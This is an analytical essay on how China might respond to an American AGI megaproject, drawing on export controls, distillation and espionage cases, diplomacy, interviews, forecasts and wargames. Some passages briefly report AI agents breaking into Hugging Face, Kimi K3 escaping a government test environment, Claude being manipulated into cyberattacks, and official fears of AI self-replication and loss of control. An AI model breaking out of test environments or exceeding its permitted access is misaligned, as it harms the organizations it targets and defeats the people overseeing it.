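In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organizations access so they could protect their own systems. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, as Lawfare recounted that October in an article on Washington's "de facto" licensing of AI models.

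These measures changed little for Chinese customers, at least officially. Anthropic had never offered its Claude models in China, and in September 2025 it had also barred companies elsewhere that were mostly Chinese-owned. But the restrictions resembled a megaproject in one important way. Washington could now switch off the best American AI, and Chinese researchers could not examine it.

Chinese officials reacted to this more clearly than to Stargate or Genesis. On September 13, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might endanger the computer systems that China's essential services depend on, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He called for comprehensive improvements to AI security. VandeHei reports that Chen also warned of AI-driven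 "cognitive warfare" against China and threats to its political system.

Chen named the American models he was responding to, but he wanted protection and did not ask for a Chinese program to build something stronger. The export controls that China's commerce ministry drafted that autumn were also defensive.

Much of what China has published on loss of control predates Mythos, though it looks like a reaction to it. The Straits Times traces it to a September 2024 safety framework, which did not rule out future AI copying itself, acquiring resources and competing with people for control. A year later, regulators added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. They issued rules for AI agents in May 2026, a month before the Commerce Department's order. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a newer framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating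 trend".

Chinese regulators had thus described something like an intelligence explosion before the United States restricted any AI model. In the game-theoretic models, such a belief could push China to match a US megaproject. So far, it has instead led to rules for developers and requirements that users keep the final say over what agents do.

Some state media distrust the American warnings. The *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. If many officials share that suspicion, American warnings will not persuade them that AGI is near, and they may see the warnings as another attempt to hold China back.

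The restrictions also gave Chinese companies a selling point. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. China could benefit from American secrecy this way without spending anything on its own program. Chinese models carry similar risks, though. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

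### No central program has appeared

No public evidence shows that Beijing has started a centralized AGI program, or pooled chips and researchers for one, since Stargate was announced. Transformer found no such move in 2026. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), a podcast recorded that June, Kyle Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" and said that most Chinese developers care more about applications.

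The other guest, R. David Edelman, a former White House official now at MIT, agreed that China is pursuing applications but did not think this made it relaxed about competition. In his view, American officials often use the idea of a race to justify policies they already want, while in China the race is a more genuine political and economic imperative. A government under that kind of pressure could still respond by investing in factories and chips.

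China has shown that it can run a secret crash program. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is used to make the most advanced chips. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes, and former engineers of the Dutch manufacturer ASML worked at the laboratory under false names. People involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The prototype could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

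The lithography project had been running for about six years when Reuters described it, so China did not start it because of Stargate. Outsiders can overlook a concentrated national effort for years, which is a reason to be careful about concluding that China has no AGI program. But a few specialists can build a lithography machine in one guarded building. A program to match the United States would need hundreds of thousands of chips that are already in use, and their owners and customers would notice if they were diverted.

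The project also shows Beijing's priorities. Beijing concentrated people and money on the equipment that American and Dutch export controls had stopped China from buying, and left AI models to companies.

### Distillation

Distillation is the best-documented way Chinese labs have benefited from American models. Brookings notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported attempts to train rival models on their outputs. Anthropic gave the most detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

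Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges, nearly 80%, to MiniMax and only about 150,000, or 1%, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. It held the records, so it was well placed to do this. The accusation is credible but not publicly proven, because outsiders could not check the underlying data. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has lobbied for tighter chip controls.

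China has called American accusations of AI theft "groundless", according to a headline in The Straits Times. DeepSeek said in a 2025 article in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data might contain some.

How much the labs could have learned depends on the stage of training. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many, so nobody could build a frontier model from these exchanges alone. Later stages of training need far less data. DeepSeek passed much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models using only 800,000 examples, about a twentieth of the number of exchanges Anthropic reported.

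Chinese companies' distillation of American models does not look like a response to American programs. Microsoft researchers reportedly noticed suspicious use of OpenAI's models in the autumn of 2024, months before Stargate. Anthropic accused companies of distillation but offered no evidence that Beijing had directed them. A company with too few chips has a commercial reason to learn from a better model, whatever Washington does. Chinese companies could distill a megaproject's models only if the project let outsiders use them.

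### Espionage

The strongest attribution of AI espionage comes from a January 2026 verdict, in which a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while setting up a company in China.

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but not that the government had sent him. He started copying files in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so he was not responding to the American moves considered here.

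In a second case, the American company Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had manipulated its AI, Claude, into attacking about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state. Some security researchers complained that the company had not published the technical evidence others would need to confirm this. Beijing denies sponsoring hacking.

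Neither case involved stealing the weights of a leading model, which would be the obvious target in a megaproject, or attempting the sabotage that some theorists predict. Allegations of spying connected with Nvidia and a Chinese national surfaced later in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they did not come up when Trump met Xi that November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

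These cases show that people with links to China have the skill and motive to steal American AI technology, but not that an American announcement makes them try harder. Testing that would require the number of attempted thefts before and after the Stargate announcement, and counterintelligence agencies do not publish such figures.

### Critical minerals

The motive for China's mineral controls is easier to test, because the commerce ministry announces them on known dates. According to VandeHei, China dominates 19 of the 20 minerals that the International Energy Agency tracks and has put export controls on half of them "as a way to slow us down". The agency tracks these minerals because they matter for energy, but AI hardware needs many of them too. The timing of the controls suggests a narrower motive than slowing American AI.

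| Chinese control | What had just happened |
|---|---|
| December 3, 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | New American chip controls on December 2 |
| February 4, 2025: licenses for tungsten, indium and three other metals | American tariffs took effect that day |
| April 4, 2025: licenses for seven rare earths | Trump announced much larger tariffs on April 2 |
| October 9, 2025: much wider rare-earth rules | The US extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries on September 29 |

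The February controls were probably a response to the tariffs, not to Stargate, which was announced two weeks earlier. China announced them within minutes of the tariffs taking effect, as part of a package of trade measures. Beijing says such controls are meant to protect national security and prevent weapons proliferation, but that does not explain the timing.

Genesis is a cleaner test of how Beijing responds to American AI moves. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China suspended the October rules for a year, beginning on November 10. Trump launched Genesis two weeks after the suspension began, and Beijing left it in place. In September 2026 the two leaders endorsed extending the results of the Kuala Lumpur trade talks that had led to the suspension, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry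 of Foreign Affairs.

China has restricted mineral exports to retaliate against tariffs and export controls, usually within days, but has not visibly done so against an American AI program. Perhaps this is because tariffs and controls do immediate damage, and Beijing can offer to lift its own restrictions if Washington withdraws its measures. It is hard to imagine what Washington would have offered to withdraw over Genesis.

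China could still use these export controls against a US megaproject. The October 2025 rules included case-by-case review of exports destined for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. Chinese officials could revive those rules much faster than they could build a data center, and new American chip controls accompanying the project would give them a familiar reason to do so.

### Chinese-led governance bodies

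The World AI Cooperation Organization began work on July 16, 2026, with 29 founding countries, according to *From technology challenger to rule maker* (2026), an opinion article in the state magazine Beijing Review. Xi called the organization a milestone and presented it as a way for developing countries to help shape the rules for AI. Asia Times reported that China had formed partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at the Shanghai conference that week.

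Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization in July 2025, three days after the White House published an AI Action Plan in which it promised to win the race. Beijing had probably planned the proposal before the Action Plan came out, since diplomats would have needed more than three days to prepare a proposal for an international organization. China had put forward its first global initiative on AI governance in October 2023, and Li was speaking at an annual conference whose date had been fixed long before.

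The motive behind this effort is disputed, though who is behind it is not. Beijing Review links the organization to cheap open-weight models, which give poorer countries a practical reason to work with China. On that account, the organization mainly serves to spread Chinese technology and influence, and would make sense even if American companies had no interest in AGI.

Beijing could respond asymmetrically by using the organization to demand limits on an American project, but it would have trouble enforcing them. At the November summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He would probably not accept rules written by a body that China created. Other countries' disapproval might still matter if the project needed their land, electricity or chip factories.

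### The AI talks of 2026

China and the United States had talked about AI before, with little result. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, but the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing during the visit (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

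Trump and Xi arrived at the September summit in Washington with different public positions on AI. Trump wrote that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is", while Xi wanted development to remain "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

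Bessent then said the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting on November 19, the American and Chinese accounts differed more than they had in September.

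| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Guardrails, November | Trump said the leaders agreed that some were needed | No mention |
| Human control, November | Bessent said people must be involved in major military actions | Xi said AI in general must stay under human control |

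According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI. The account does not mention guardrails or military AI, and it does not report a session of the dialogue that both governments had promised for November.

Trump gave no details of the guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described them only as a minimum for managing AI safety, and reported that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Bessent described the military understanding on television the next day, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how it would work. The September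 agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel is well established because both governments published it, while the evidence for the November understanding comes from American officials.

China had several reasons to talk that were unrelated to an American AGI program. Its regulators had worried about loss of control since 2024, a serious incident had just occurred at Hugging Face, and both governments were trying to stabilize a trade truce. Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead.

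On November 16, three days before Xi and Trump met, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls and restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centers. Xi still attended the meeting and asked for more coordination on AI safety. That is encouraging, but China did suspend nuclear arms talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

The commitments the two governments have published do not limit how much compute either side uses or what it may train. An American megaproject would break none of them, and China would have no agreed right to inspect it. To respond with diplomacy, Beijing would have to ask for limits that are not yet under discussion. Chinese officials might be able to use the incident channel to ask what the project was for.

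The White House said the United States and China had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI, though Chinese documents still use "AI". If Trump later announced a national superintelligence project, officials in Beijing would first have to work out, perhaps by asking, whether he meant a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything or more data centers.

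## Interviews, forecasts and simulations of a Chinese response

China has had no American AGI project to react to, so people studying how it would respond have interviewed Chinese researchers and executives or imagined the reaction in scenarios and games.

### What might wake Beijing up

In late 2024, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" could backfire*, his notes from two weeks of conversations in China. The people he met described an AI industry with plenty of skill but little money and little political will behind it. When Todd asked what might change that, most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile US government-led project would be the fastest way, especially if its stated goal was American dominance.

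This is the most direct testimony published on the question, but it is weak evidence. Todd did not name his sources, "one suggestion" may have come from one person, and more people told him they had no idea. An alarmed Chinese government might also choose an asymmetric response instead of a matching program.

Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project might be self-defeating, and that Americans who wanted to keep their lead would do better to stay quiet and hope China stayed indifferent. If Washington went ahead anyway, it would need much stricter export controls. But earlier controls turned China's semiconductor policy into a crash effort, so stricter ones might slow a Chinese AGI program while making Beijing more likely to start one.

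### Whether belief in AGI has grown

Visitors in 2026 heard much more about AGI than Todd had, at least from companies and researchers. Thompson interviewed a dozen experts that September and found them growing less sure that China wasn't "AGI-pilled". He cites a leaked transcript of a May investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder appeared devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers were also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without people.

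A leaked remark is usually better evidence of belief than a public one, though a founder speaking to investors still has a reason to promote the company. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people think, though he called himself an outlier. In November jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese AI companies were "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expected human-level AI but not superintelligence. People with those beliefs would have reason to build AGI but less reason to panic if the Americans built it first.

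Researchers inside the labs seemed less interested in such questions. *Mandate of AI*, an essay about a nine-day group trip that began in late April 2026, describes many of them as intensely focused on the technology. They did not seem to share the Silicon Valley idea that AI developers must also think through the fate of humanity. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) adds that many of the core researchers its group met were doctoral students on one- or two-year internships, with full access to the labs' data and computing systems. That group visited from April 26 to May 4, also nine days, so the two accounts may come from the same trip.

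Reports conflict on the general mood. In June, WIRED's *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too* described alarm among Chinese experts, after its reporter attended a Beijing conference with sessions on recursive self-improvement and humanoid robots. Three months later, Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, found that Chinese developers dismissed American alarm as hypocrisy, saw loss of control as an American problem, and wanted to overtake the United States.

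Both reports may be accurate, since conference experts and company developers have different jobs and audiences. Both groups also appear to take very capable AI seriously. But the introduction to Lin's article makes the stronger claim that China is pooling all its forces to take the lead, which the ownership and location of China's chips don't support.

Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in Beijing and Shanghai in the summer of 2026. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he recorded the series under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Nobody can check whether he and Todd met similar people, so their trips make a poor before-and-after comparison. An earlier episode, Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, has a named guest, Brian Tse of the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia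 AI. The episode presents China's approach as pragmatic and treats Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H20 chips as a sign that China was not in an all-out race to AGI.

Belief in AGI has probably grown at Chinese AI companies since 2024, but the interviews contain much less evidence that it has grown in the government. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but he did not say that they expect AGI soon. He also doubted that superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage, and said nuclear security specialists have trouble accepting that it would. If Chinese military planners share these doubts, an American AGI project would frighten Beijing less than the project's supporters assume.

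### What Chinese interviewees can say

Chinese experts have reasons to be careful about what they say. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that savvy people generally avoid expressing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that a prominent person may repeat an official message without agreeing with it. The official line favors open cooperation and practical applications, so a scientist who wanted a crash program might not say so to a foreign visitor.

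Even well-placed people may not know what the state is planning. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, leaders of Chinese labs said that the government had not pressured them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Public reports were already describing the commerce ministry's talks with companies about export limits. Perhaps the leaders did not regard those talks as pressure, or preferred not to mention them. Three months later, the ministry published its draft controls. The lab leaders gave little warning of a measure that directly affected their business, so their silence about an AGI program is weak evidence that none is planned.

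Tan Zhu (2026), a commentator linked to Chinese state media, remarked that many people from the American AI world tour China, go home and write long posts about it. Hosts who expect such posts have an incentive to show their guests a confident and peaceful industry. The podcaster Dwarkesh wrote in *Notes on China*, after visiting six places in two weeks, that he had no illusions about understanding the country. None of these visitors reported asking a Politburo member how China would respond, though the Politburo's opinion would matter most.

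### The argument over fast following

In November 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that China had no interest in an AGI race, so the US would be racing alone. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reproduces nearly all of the argument. According to Gwern, Chinese scientists were superb at following up ideas but avoided daring leaps, and officials would not risk a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic approval from the very top. Gwern expected China to let the Americans make the breakthrough, then copy it and sell it more cheaply.

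Gwern based this on a podcast by Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who had just spent three weeks in China. Hsu reported "quiet confidence" among Chinese scientists, investors and technologists. Gwern took this to mean apathy, a belief that China could always catch up later.

A commenter called 1a3orn then posted what Hsu had actually said and called Gwern's version a "somewhat lossy reflection" of it. Hsu had said that China would do the AI training it needed and would not fall far behind in the race for AGI or superintelligence. He had also said that national plans already existed to build data centers, power them and make their chips in China. Hsu later clarified that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier in AI, though he thought top officials were less susceptible to grand visions of the technology.

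The transcript also gives less support to Gwern's view of Chinese science than his summary suggests. Hsu's complaint about "mafia" behavior, in which professors promote their own students and chase citations, was mainly about theoretical physics. He thought it was spreading in the West too, and saw no such obstacle in applied science or in building large experiments. By Hsu's account, Yu Min worked out the key mechanism of the hydrogen bomb without help from spies, so he wasn't copying the Americans, though they had tested theirs 15 years before China did.

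Hsu's account is better evidence than Gwern's summary of it, but his sources were unnamed, and he said he had to keep much of what he learned confidential. Officials announced a large national data-center plan two months later, which fits what he heard and means Gwern was wrong to say that there was no investment. But Hsu described a plan to keep up with the frontier rather than to reach AGI first. Nothing he described would qualify as a matching program, so the two accounts are closer on that point than the argument suggests.

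Hsu's contacts also told him that American chip restrictions had forced China's semiconductor companies to coordinate more closely than before, which fits Chan's account of how the restrictions changed Chinese policy.

### How Gwern's forecast did

In November 2024, Gwern's *The State of Chinese AI* set out an "extreme bear case" and gave readers questions to ask 6, 12 and 18 months later to test it.

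The question for the six-month mark was where the latest result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from. By May 2025 China was a good answer, because DeepSeek had released R1 that January, although R1 followed an approach that OpenAI had demonstrated first. The question for one year was whether the world's best AI data center was in mainland China, and it was not. The question for 18 months was whether people were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better. In May 2026 the best models were still American, and Chinese ones were roughly half a year behind.

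Gwern was mostly right that China would keep following, but he was wrong about the lack of will. Three months after he asked who in China would want to splurge on big data centers, Alibaba made its pledge of 380 billion yuan. Chinese use of AI also grew enormously. An American megaproject would now face an industry that is already spending heavily, not the apathetic one he described. Gwern said he didn't hold the bear case too strongly, since China was far away and he knew no Mandarin.

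In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern imagines the United States reaching AGI and demonstrating it. Xi then realizes his mistake and declares a national emergency, and China starts racing toward its own AGI within a year. Todd's source thought the announcement of a US project could prompt a Chinese response, while Gwern expects the project's success to prompt it.

Nuclear history partly supports Gwern. The Soviet Union had a small atomic program before the bombing of Hiroshima, but Stalin made it a top priority only afterward. But a year seems too short for China to reproduce AGI. China might need most of that year to get its stored H200 chips running, and the American system could have improved a great deal by then.

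Gwern asks Americans who favor a race what they would do with a lead of only a year or two. They could sabotage Chinese laboratories, seek a ban on rival systems, bomb data centers, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* raises a similar question about America's goal. The answer also affects China's choice, because Beijing could accept trailing a rival that planned to sell its AGI, but waiting would be much more dangerous if the rival planned sabotage.

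A fast follower needs access to the leader's work. Chorzempa says Chinese labs expect American ones to deal with the hard problems of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and security, and hope to use the results. A secret US megaproject would release neither its models nor its safety research. China might then know that AGI was possible but have to build it without the American research on controlling it.

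### The Chinese program in *AI 2027*

The best-known picture of a Chinese crash program comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month.

In the story, China's leader prefers factories to software and at first avoids a big push on AI. By the middle of 2026, hawks in the Party persuade him that he can't ignore the race, and he starts to nationalize AI research. Companies begin sharing their discoveries, and over the following year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent. The state builds a huge, closely guarded data center beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese spies prepare to steal OpenBrain's model weights and succeed in February 2027.

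| *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese models are about six months behind | Most experts put the gap at about half a year |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | At most 14%, if the US has six times as much as China |
| Labs start pooling their research under state direction | No public sign of this |
| Almost half of China's AI compute works for one group | Chips remain divided among many companies |
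| More than 80% of new chips go to one site | About 600,000 H200s sit in storage in Hong Kong |

The forecast described China's technical position very well but has so far described its politics badly. This may be partly because events are running later than predicted. But even a delay makes the H200 limits hard to explain, because a leader committed to the push would want those chips in use.

In the scenario, a private American company's progress is enough to make China centralize, which has not happened so far. That decision was written into the story, so it isn't independent evidence that Beijing would make it.

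Their reason for it still deserves attention. A country with little compute gains more from concentrating it than a country with plenty. Half of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute would be 1.35 million H100-equivalents, somewhat less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. By centralizing, China could come close to the compute of one leading American lab, which it probably could not do soon in any other way. If Beijing ever decides that it must compete at the frontier, the scenario is a reasonable guide to how it might do so.

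### Games in which Americans play China

Simulations let people react to one another, which a written scenario does not. But the exercises closest to this subject are mostly about American choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a sequence of RAND's Day After AGI exercises that used a scenario called Two Moonshots, which combined a national security crisis with a sign that transformative AI was approaching. A simulated national security adviser then led a discussion of what the United States should do.

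Players in the exercise who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage gave more aggressive advice. This is useful evidence of how the belief affects people, and Chinese officials who held it might react similarly. But the players were advising Washington, and the scenario scripted China's conduct, so the exercise could not show what China would choose.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended in August that the government run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. We would learn more about a Chinese response from an exercise in which a Chinese team decides what to do about an American project.

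Putting Americans on the Chinese team would create another problem, mirror imaging, in which players assume that an adversary thinks as they do. This would be especially damaging in an AGI game, because American players may bring a belief in AGI that Chinese leaders don't share. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated conflict over Taiwan in which Americans played China, and warns that mirror imaging may have affected one of their decisions. The team playing China eventually invaded Taiwan. The report attributes the invasion both to aggressive moves by human advisers and to cautious moves by an AI system, so it is hard to draw a lesson about either approach.

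Replacing people with AI players makes a game easier to repeat but doesn't show how Chinese leaders think. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Their article for War on the Rocks also covers the weaknesses of games with human players. Organizers usually run them only a few times, the players' backgrounds affect the results in ways that are hard to measure, and people are more inclined to act in a game than they would be in reality. That last bias would favor a dramatic response to an American project over the patient one Beijing has chosen so far.

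A simulation can still reveal a misunderstanding that neither side expected. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation he helped organize. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Washington might expect to reassure Beijing by describing an AGI project as defensive or promising to share its benefits, but Swaine's experience suggests that Chinese officials could take the same announcement as preparation for an attack.
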